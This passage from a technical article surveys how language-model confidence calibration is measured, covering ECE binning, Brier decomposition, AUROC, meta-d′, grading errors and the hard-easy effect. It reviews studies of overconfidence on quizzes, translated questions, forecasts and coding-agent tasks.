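| Overconfidence | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | Near 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | Lower |
| Brier score | 0.285 | 0.165 | 0.24 | Lower |
| – reliability | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0 | Lower |
| – resolution | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | Higher |
| Log score | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | Lower |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | Higher |

The least informative model can have the lowest ECE. Model C has a perfect ECE, and Model B has the worst of the three. Yet someone using Model B could accept the five answers given 0.9 confidence and check only the rest, while someone using Model C would have to check everything or nothing.

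The same thing happens with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, an internal probe and agreement among ten samples on 842 questions. The small Qwen2.5 models tested answered 28% of the questions correctly.

| Source of confidence | ECE (10 bins) | ECE (15 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
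|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. The researchers had recalibrated it beforehand, and the recalibrated values stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, much like Model C's constant 0.6. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, they never went above 0.5. Agreement had about twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, which was enough to give it a better Brier score.

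### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. If one bin covered everything from 0.5 to 1, Model B's ECE would be 0.15 instead of 0.25, because its two errors are in opposite directions and would partly cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the probe and stated confidence had almost equal scores with 10 bins but clearly different scores with 15.

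Using more bins creates a different problem, because each bin then contains fewer answers and its accuracy depends more on chance. ECE counts every chance deviation as an error, whether it is up or down. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that binned ECE therefore comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, a model that always gives a confidence of 0.6 and has a 60% chance of being right each time would have an average ECE of 0.12 on ten questions, nearly as high as Model A's, and 0.012 on 1,000 questions. But if a perfectly calibrated model spread its 1,000 answers evenly over ten bins, its ECE would still average about 0.03. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of the measure with squared gaps, that the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins is small relative to the number of answers.

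Language models repeat a few confidence values, so most equal-width bins are nearly empty, while one or two near the top hold almost all the answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which tests models in African languages, notes that equal-width bins are biased in such cases. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for a confidence of exactly 1.0, which separates claims of certainty from answers given a confidence of 0.95.

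Other researchers let the data determine the bins or avoid bins altogether. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) smooths the data instead of binning it. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that, on artificial data, ECE with fixed bins changed by up to 0.02 as the number of bins went from 5 to 50, while versions with adaptive bins or a correction for sampling noise stayed stable. An ECE difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two papers that binned their answers differently is therefore weak evidence that one model is better calibrated.

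The Brier score and AUROC don't need bins, but splitting the Brier score into parts usually does, because continuous confidence values rarely repeat. Siegert explains that with bins, the parts no longer add up exactly to the score. For stated confidence in the table above, the parts add up to 0.172, but the score is 0.171.

### Errors in grading

All these scores assume that someone has correctly marked each answer right or wrong. If a grader marked one of Model C's six right answers wrong, the model's measured accuracy would fall to 0.5, and a perfectly calibrated model would appear overconfident by 0.1.

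Random grading errors make discrimination look weaker than it is. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives a formula for this. If the grader reverses a share e of its marks at random, the measured AUROC is:

AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e

When right and wrong answers are equally common, reversing 10% of the marks would make an AUROC of 0.90 appear as 0.82. The drop is larger for an accurate model. If 90 of 100 answers are right, reversing 10% of the marks puts 9 right answers among the 18 marked wrong, and the same AUROC would appear as about 0.70.

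Random grading errors affect all confidence methods alike, but errors related to confidence can favour some methods over others. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) scored eight ways of estimating uncertainty with seven automatic graders, on four models and four datasets. Several of the graders measured how much an answer's wording overlapped with a reference answer, which penalised long answers. Some of the confidence methods, such as multiplying token probabilities, also penalised long answers, and this shared bias made them look better than they were.

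Answer length, treated as a measure of uncertainty, did about as well as serious methods under those graders but came last when language models did the grading. Model graders also agreed best with human markers on 450 samples. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend them, but warn that if the same model both grades the answers and supplies the confidence, its mistakes in the two roles may be related.

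Biased grading can produce a false finding. A spot check of 1,200 judgements in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the automatic grader had missed 30.1% of correct answers, mostly because of unlisted alternative names and wordy replies. The paper wrongly assumed that this affected all conditions alike. A later revision of a second paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), reports that the grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Earlier versions of that paper had concluded that less accurate models had more informative confidence. With corrected marks, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, its confidence fell from the most informative of four models to the third most informative, and Cacioli withdrew the conclusion.

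Some graders are more accurate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* checked 500 automatically graded answers, reading all 214 that didn't exactly match a reference answer or a listed alternative. It confirmed 210 of the marks and changed two, and the ECE of all three confidence methods stayed the same to four decimal places.

### The chosen answer or every option

To score calibration on a multiple-choice test, a researcher can use either the model's confidence in the option it chose or the probabilities it gave to all the options. Michael and colleagues asked models for a probability for every option, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated ECE from the chosen option's probability alone.

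Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and wrongly answers Sydney, giving it a probability of 60%. In one case it gives Canberra the other 40%. In another it gives Canberra 10% and Melbourne 30%. The Brier score for the chosen option is 0.36 in both cases. Brier's original formula, which includes every option, gives 0.72 in the first case and 1.26 in the second. Lower scores are better, so the original formula favors the first case, in which the model gave the right answer a higher probability.

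Calculating ECE over every answer option can hide serious miscalibration. If a model taking a ten-option test always gives its choice 90%, spreads the rest evenly and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.30 for the chosen option but only 0.06 averaged over all ten, because the other nine probabilities are close to zero and nearly correct. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* similarly warns that averages over many categories can mask severe miscalibration in one of them. A low ECE on a test with many options is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which probabilities were included.

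### Why AUROC depends on ability

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it does not automatically change when a model gets more answers right, but it does depend on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates questions whose chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a confidence method that reports this chance for each question, whatever the answer. The method has a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. On a set of equally difficult questions, its AUROC would be 0.50.

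One remedy is to compare languages on questions of similar difficulty. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* sorts questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, calculates AUROC within each group for English and for African languages, and averages the results.

A deeper problem is that a model better at the task also has better evidence about its own mistakes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, describes this precisely. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory treats each sentence as producing some amount of evidence on a single scale. Positive sentences produce more on average than negative ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The model answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

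The distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). Researchers estimate it from the hit rate, which is the share of positive sentences called positive, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negative sentences called positive:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations. A hit rate of 84% gives about 1 and a false-alarm rate of 16% gives about −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

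An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far the evidence is from the criterion. When d′ is high, most right answers are far from the criterion and the few errors are close to it, so the two are easy to tell apart. They are harder to tell apart when d′ is low, because both are close to the criterion. The table gives the AUROC the theory implies for an ideal observer with no bias towards either answer.

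| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers make perfect use of the evidence they have. An AUROC of 0.66 can therefore be the best possible result on one task and a poor one on another.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

To correct for this, psychologists work backwards from the confidence ratings. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the ratings actually observed. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

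M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose a model has a d′ of 3, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as an ideal observer's would with a d′ of 2. Its M-ratio is 2/3, or about 0.67. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also describes a version that subtracts d′ instead of dividing by it.

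Servajean and Servajean used the M-ratio to test GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others.

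| Model | Task | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
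| Mistral Medium | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral Medium | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Medium | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio was below 1, so all three models' confidence reflected only part of the evidence available to them. DeepSeek's AUROC suggests that its confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones when it judged sentiment, but hardly at all when it looked for a missing "the". Its M-ratio did not differ significantly between the tasks, which suggests that its AUROC was lower on the second task because it was worse at finding the missing word. Across the nine results, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

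The two measures can rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral had on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). The AUROC is more useful for deciding which answers to check, because it measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on that task. To find out whether the model's confidence or its ability needs improvement, the M-ratio is more useful.

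Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models became more cautious when a mistake carried more risk. They repeated the tasks without confidence ratings, using prompts that described one of the two answers as high-risk. In most cases the criterion moved so that the model needed stronger evidence before giving the risky answer. GPT-5's criterion moved most. On the sentiment task it went from −0.63 to 0.93 depending on which answer was risky, while DeepSeek's went only from 0.14 to 0.31.

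The M-ratio also has weaknesses. It relies on the theory's bell-shaped distributions, and Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence from psychology that it partly depends on ability and on a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

### Open-ended questions

Most questions people ask a chatbot do not have two possible answers. A model asked to name Australia's capital is not choosing between "positive" and "negative", so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′. Researchers have sometimes used "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories. Cacioli did this in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but now argues that it is a mistake, because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Servajean and Servajean write, more cautiously, that relabelling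 answers this way may break the method's assumptions.

Cacioli replaces the M-ratio with a measure from information theory, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan had proposed for studies of people. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness. For a model that gets six of ten answers right, it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.673. Model B's answers at 0.9 confidence are all correct, so they have no remaining entropy. Its answers at 0.6 are correct one time in five, which leaves an entropy of 0.500. The average remaining entropy is 0.250, so knowing the confidence removes 0.423 of the 0.673, a share of 0.63. For Models A and C, the share is 0.

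The measure does not assume bell-shaped distributions and works with any number of possible answers. With a small sample of answers, however, chance patterns look like information. Cacioli estimates this effect by repeatedly shuffling the confidence values among the answers, then subtracts it from the result.

Cacioli applied the measure to four open models with about 8 billion parameters, using the average log probability of the answer's tokens as confidence. The models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (settings for how random the output is), for a total of 224,000 trials. The table gives the results for 5,000 trivia questions at the standard temperature. For the two models at the extremes, it also gives the accuracy on the half of the answers with the highest confidence.

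| Model | Accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 48% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58% | 0.26 | 0.83 | – |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 56% | 0.21 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 63% | 0.15 | 0.76 | 80% |

Gemma was the most accurate model but had the least informative confidence, so dropping its less confident answers raised its accuracy by only 17 percentage points, compared with 26 for the Llama base model. Every model's confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Cacioli cautions that the corrected grader still misses some right answers, more for some models than others, so small differences between models may not be real.

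In this study, the new measure ranked the four models exactly as AUROC did on both sets of questions, so it would not have changed any conclusion about which model's confidence was most informative. It also doesn't adjust for how much evidence a model had about each answer, which is the M-ratio's main purpose, because dividing by H(correct) adjusts only for how often the model is right. For the ideal observers described earlier, the share of uncertainty removed would be about 0.06 at a d′ of 1 and 0.19 at a d′ of 2, even though both use their evidence perfectly. For open-ended questions, researchers can measure how informative a model's confidence is, but they don't yet have an equally direct way to tell how informative it could have been.

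## How far confidence exceeds accuracy, on short questions and long tasks

Language models are overconfident on average, but by how much depends heavily on the questions. Michael and colleagues gave the same questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers called the other six chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

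The researchers preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. Each model gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The models' confidence in their chosen answers averaged 88%, but only 79% of those answers were right, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

The table averages the results of the 11 models on five of the six question sets.

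| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about reading passages | 94% | 82% | −12 |

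The models were overconfident on the sets with low accuracy and underconfident on the two easiest sets, so the overall gap of 9 points depends on the mix of questions. If all six sets counted equally, average confidence would be 80% and average accuracy 73%.

The logic puzzles show the pattern most clearly, because they split the models into two groups. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini models got 95% to 97% of them right, while the other seven models got between 29% and 45%. The strong group's average accuracy was 59 points higher, but its average confidence was only 16 points higher (94% against 78%). GPT-4o was slightly more confident than o3 (86% against 82%), but it got 36% of the puzzles right and o3 got 97%.

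The researchers analyzed only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles, those that every model had answered in a usable form. They also left out 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them. Those replies may have been the models' most accurate expressions of doubt, but there were too few to change the averages much.

On HaluEval, "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were true, which was 52%. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, while o3's was 54%.

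### LifeEval

Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in many ways besides difficulty, so comparing question sets leaves the cause uncertain. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty but not the type of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and a minimum age that the person reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age.

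No real person is needed to score the reply, because life tables give the probability of dying at each age. If the model guesses age k and the permitted error is r years, the true probability that the guess is close enough is:

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. Sᵢ is the probability that the person, who has already reached age a, will survive to age i:

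Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

For a man who has reached 25, the chance of dying at 80 is the chance of surviving every year from 25 to 79, multiplied by the chance that an 80-year-old man dies within the year. Adding up the chances for every age in the permitted range gives the probability that the guess will succeed. The researchers took the yearly probabilities of death from the US Social Security Administration's tables.

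Unlike most tests, LifeEval has a true probability for every reply, so the researchers can calculate the best possible guess. Always making that guess would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Reasoning models reached 54.2% and chat models 52.8%, so both kinds guessed nearly as well as possible.

The models' confidence was much less accurate. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by 46 percentage points, while the true probability rose by 82.

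Nearly all of the difference between the two kinds of model was in confidence.

| | True probability of success | Stated confidence | Mean ECE | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

The last column comes from a regression of overconfidence on difficulty, where difficulty is 100% minus the best achievable probability. A model that adjusted its confidence perfectly would score 0, and one that guessed well but always stated the same confidence would score 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the permitted error.

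The life tables are public, so some models had probably seen them in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 22% of replies. The share was about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for o3, but below 1% for the two Claude reasoning models. In replies with no such evidence, the models were still overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

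The advantage of reasoning models is less certain, because three of the five had fewer than 50 replies left after this filtering. The two Claude models allow a cleaner comparison, with ECEs of 0.037 and 0.071 on the filtered replies, against 0.084 to 0.270 for the chat models. This still favours reasoning models, but by a smaller margin between the closest scores, 0.071 and 0.084. LifeEval also measures only one kind of self-assessment. A model can score well on it by estimating how widely lifespans vary, which may not help it detect when it has recalled a fact incorrectly.

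### Why confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones

Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions become harder. On this account, the effect can arise without vanity or modesty.

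An invented example shows how noise alone can produce the effect. Half the questions on a test are hard and half are easy, and a model gets 40% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right. The model also classifies each question as hard or easy, and 80% of its classifications are correct. Of the questions it classifies as easy, 80% are easy, so it gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of them right. By the same calculation, it gets 50% of the questions it classifies as hard right. Suppose it states these figures as its confidence.

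| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that seem easy | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Questions that seem hard | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Questions that are easy | 90% | 74% | −16 |
| Questions that are hard | 40% | 56% | +16 |

This model is perfectly calibrated, so it is not overconfident on average. But a researcher who sorts the questions by their real difficulty will find it overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones. This pattern by itself is therefore not evidence of bias. For the same reason, a researcher who tests a model only on hard questions will find overconfidence even if the model has made the best possible use of what it knows.

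Noise of this kind can't explain everything in the study. The LifeEval prompt made the difficulty explicit by stating whether the guess had to be within 1 year or 20. A model that gave nearly the same confidence for both had less trouble judging the difficulty than turning it into a number. Michael and colleagues also think that models, like people, are unaware that they lack relevant knowledge, which would raise confidence on all kinds of questions.

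The hard-easy effect can be mistaken for a trait of weak models. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 6,000 questions each and concluded that the least competent were the most overconfident, as the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger had reported in people. Most of the evidence comes from one model, Kimi K2, which had 96% confidence and 23% accuracy. On a test with four options it got 6.6% right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in reading or scoring its replies.

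Without Kimi K2, the models' ranking no longer fits the claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the remaining three (81%), but it was overconfident by 19 points, compared with 11 for the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5. Even these figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports a mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 41 for Haiku's confidence, which is impossible if every value lies between 0 and 100.

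### The same questions in African languages

Translating a question makes it harder for a model without changing the question's meaning. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, from November 2026, used translated questions to compare English with 16 African languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Wolof. Its main results come from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which answered 500 multiple-choice questions professionally translated into each language.

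Accuracy in the African languages was about half that in English, but confidence did not fall enough to match. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, ECE was 0.19 higher than in English. Discrimination was also much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English. In the African languages, stated confidence was even worse calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.56 compared with 0.43 on the same questions, while in English the two methods were about equally well calibrated.

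Some of the difference in discrimination comes from how hard the questions are. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC fell to 0.54, below the figure for all questions in the African languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* also restricted English to hard questions until accuracy was the same as in the African languages. The gap in AUROC then almost vanished, and calibration was worse in English than in the African languages. The models had answered many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly.

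Among questions that are equally difficult in English, however, 54% to 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on the measure of difficulty and the weighting of the questions. The models still got fewer of these questions right in the African languages, so the remaining gap may mean that confidence is less informative in those languages, or just that a question of medium difficulty in English is hard in Wolof.

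Suppose a service lets the model answer only the questions it is most confident about, and must make no more errors per answer than in English. On average it could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). Even if confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, low accuracy would have limited the share to 51%. Larger models did not close the gap with English. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

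### Forecasts of events after training

A model may have seen the answers to an old test during training, which makes its confidence hard to interpret. Questions about events after training avoid this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events such as elections and sports results. The outcomes all came in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The prompt told the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

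| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points |

All five models were overconfident, but with 300 questions the margin of error on accuracy is about 5 points, so Claude Opus 4.5 may have been close to calibrated. Always answering "no" would have been correct on 60% of the questions, which is close to the accuracy of the weaker models.

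Nel suggests, based on expected calibration error (ECE), that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. ECE was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but the GPT-5.2 figure is doubtful. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", so a model that expected "no" should have given a number below 50. GPT-5.2 did so only once in 300 questions. It probably gave its confidence in its own answer, so that "no, 90" meant a 90% chance of "no" but was scored as a 90% chance of "yes".

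Two of the paper's results support this reading. In the ECE calculation, only 34% of GPT-5.2's forecasts above 90% came true, but in a separate count, 72% of its answers at that level were right. Both figures can be correct if the ECE calculation measured how often the outcome was "yes". Mean confidence in the table does not have this problem, because a 10% chance of "yes" is counted there as 90% confidence in "no".

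### Benchmark figures for models from 2026

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) published Brier scores for newer models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter were spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

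Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score among the 15 models, at 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting, 0.121 at the high setting and 0.141 at the low one. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

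One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as level with the best models, but the Brier score mixes accuracy with the quality of confidence. The volunteer got 70.5% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.7%. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, they would have scored 0.208 and 0.143. Varying confidence from answer to answer therefore improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040. This suggests that the volunteer had a better sense of which answers were right, though one person is weak evidence about people in general.

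The same two leading models look very different on a harder test. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. Its calibration error resembles ECE but is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale AI's results for 18 February 2026. The last column of the table adds the approximate error each model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence every time.

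| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (0–100) | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower calibration error than Kimi K2.5 mainly because it got more questions right. Its error was close to that of a model that never expressed doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro had errors further below that level, so their stated confidence better reflected the possibility of being wrong.

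The way the exam's questions were selected makes overconfidence more likely. Scale AI accepted a question for human review only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance when it was multiple-choice. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. This selects questions that look answerable to a model but that it gets wrong, and later models may share the same misconceptions. The organisation FutureHouse also estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the exam's listed answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's own team partly confirmed this. If the listed answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one counts as overconfident.

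Claude Opus 4.6 was thus underconfident on one benchmark and badly miscalibrated on another within the same year. A single calibration figure for a model means little unless the reader knows which questions were used to measure it.

Accuracy has continued to rise. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on the exam even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If a model's accuracy rose from 34% to 53% and its confidence stayed the same, it would become 19 points less overconfident without getting any better at judging its own answers. The calibration figures above are for models older than the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so they don't show whether the newest models are better at this.

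### Coding tasks, before and after the work

Agents' tasks take longer than quiz questions and offer many more chances to go wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, from February 2026, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of problems from real software projects. A typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files, and it counts as correct if the changed program passes a set of tests.

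For each task, one agent wrote a solution, called a patch, and other agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success. One made its estimate before the work, after seeing the problem and the existing code. Another made its estimate after the work and also saw the finished patch. Neither could run the code. In a variant of the second estimate, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

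| Model and actual success rate | When and how | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
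| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Every mean estimate was at least 20 percentage points above the success rate. These gaps are far larger than the 9 points that Michael and colleagues found on short questions. But these tasks were also much harder for the models, and the hard-easy effect predicts larger gaps on harder tasks, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

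Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts put it below 30%. Bias toward their own work does not fully explain the models' overconfidence, because in a check on 25 tasks they were also overconfident about patches by another company's model.

For all three models, the estimate made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary estimate made afterwards. This is surprising, since the later agent had the same information plus the patch. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent that saw only the problem gave 45%, because it was not sure that anyone could find the setting's exact name without outside documentation.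 The agent that also saw the patch gave 82% because it found the logic sound, but the patch failed.

The statistical evidence for this advantage is weak. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the 95% intervals for AUROC are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the differences is statistically significant. The researchers point out that all three favour the earlier estimate, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if the comparisons were independent. They are not independent, because all the models worked on the same tasks.

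The evidence shows more clearly that none of the estimates was much use. Giving every task a 27% chance of success, which was Claude's overall success rate, would have produced a Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better). Claude's best method, looking for bugs, scored 0.26. The other two models also did worse with every method than if they had given every task their own overall success rate.

### Doubts during the work

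The study also collected estimates when an agent was a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a task. Falling confidence at these points could let a user stop a doomed attempt early.

| Model and actual success rate | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

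Confidence fell about as much in attempts that later succeeded as in those that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones (46 points against 38), so a user who stopped the attempts with the steepest drops would have stopped some that were going to succeed. Only Gemini's confidence scores separated successes from failures better as the attempts went on, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

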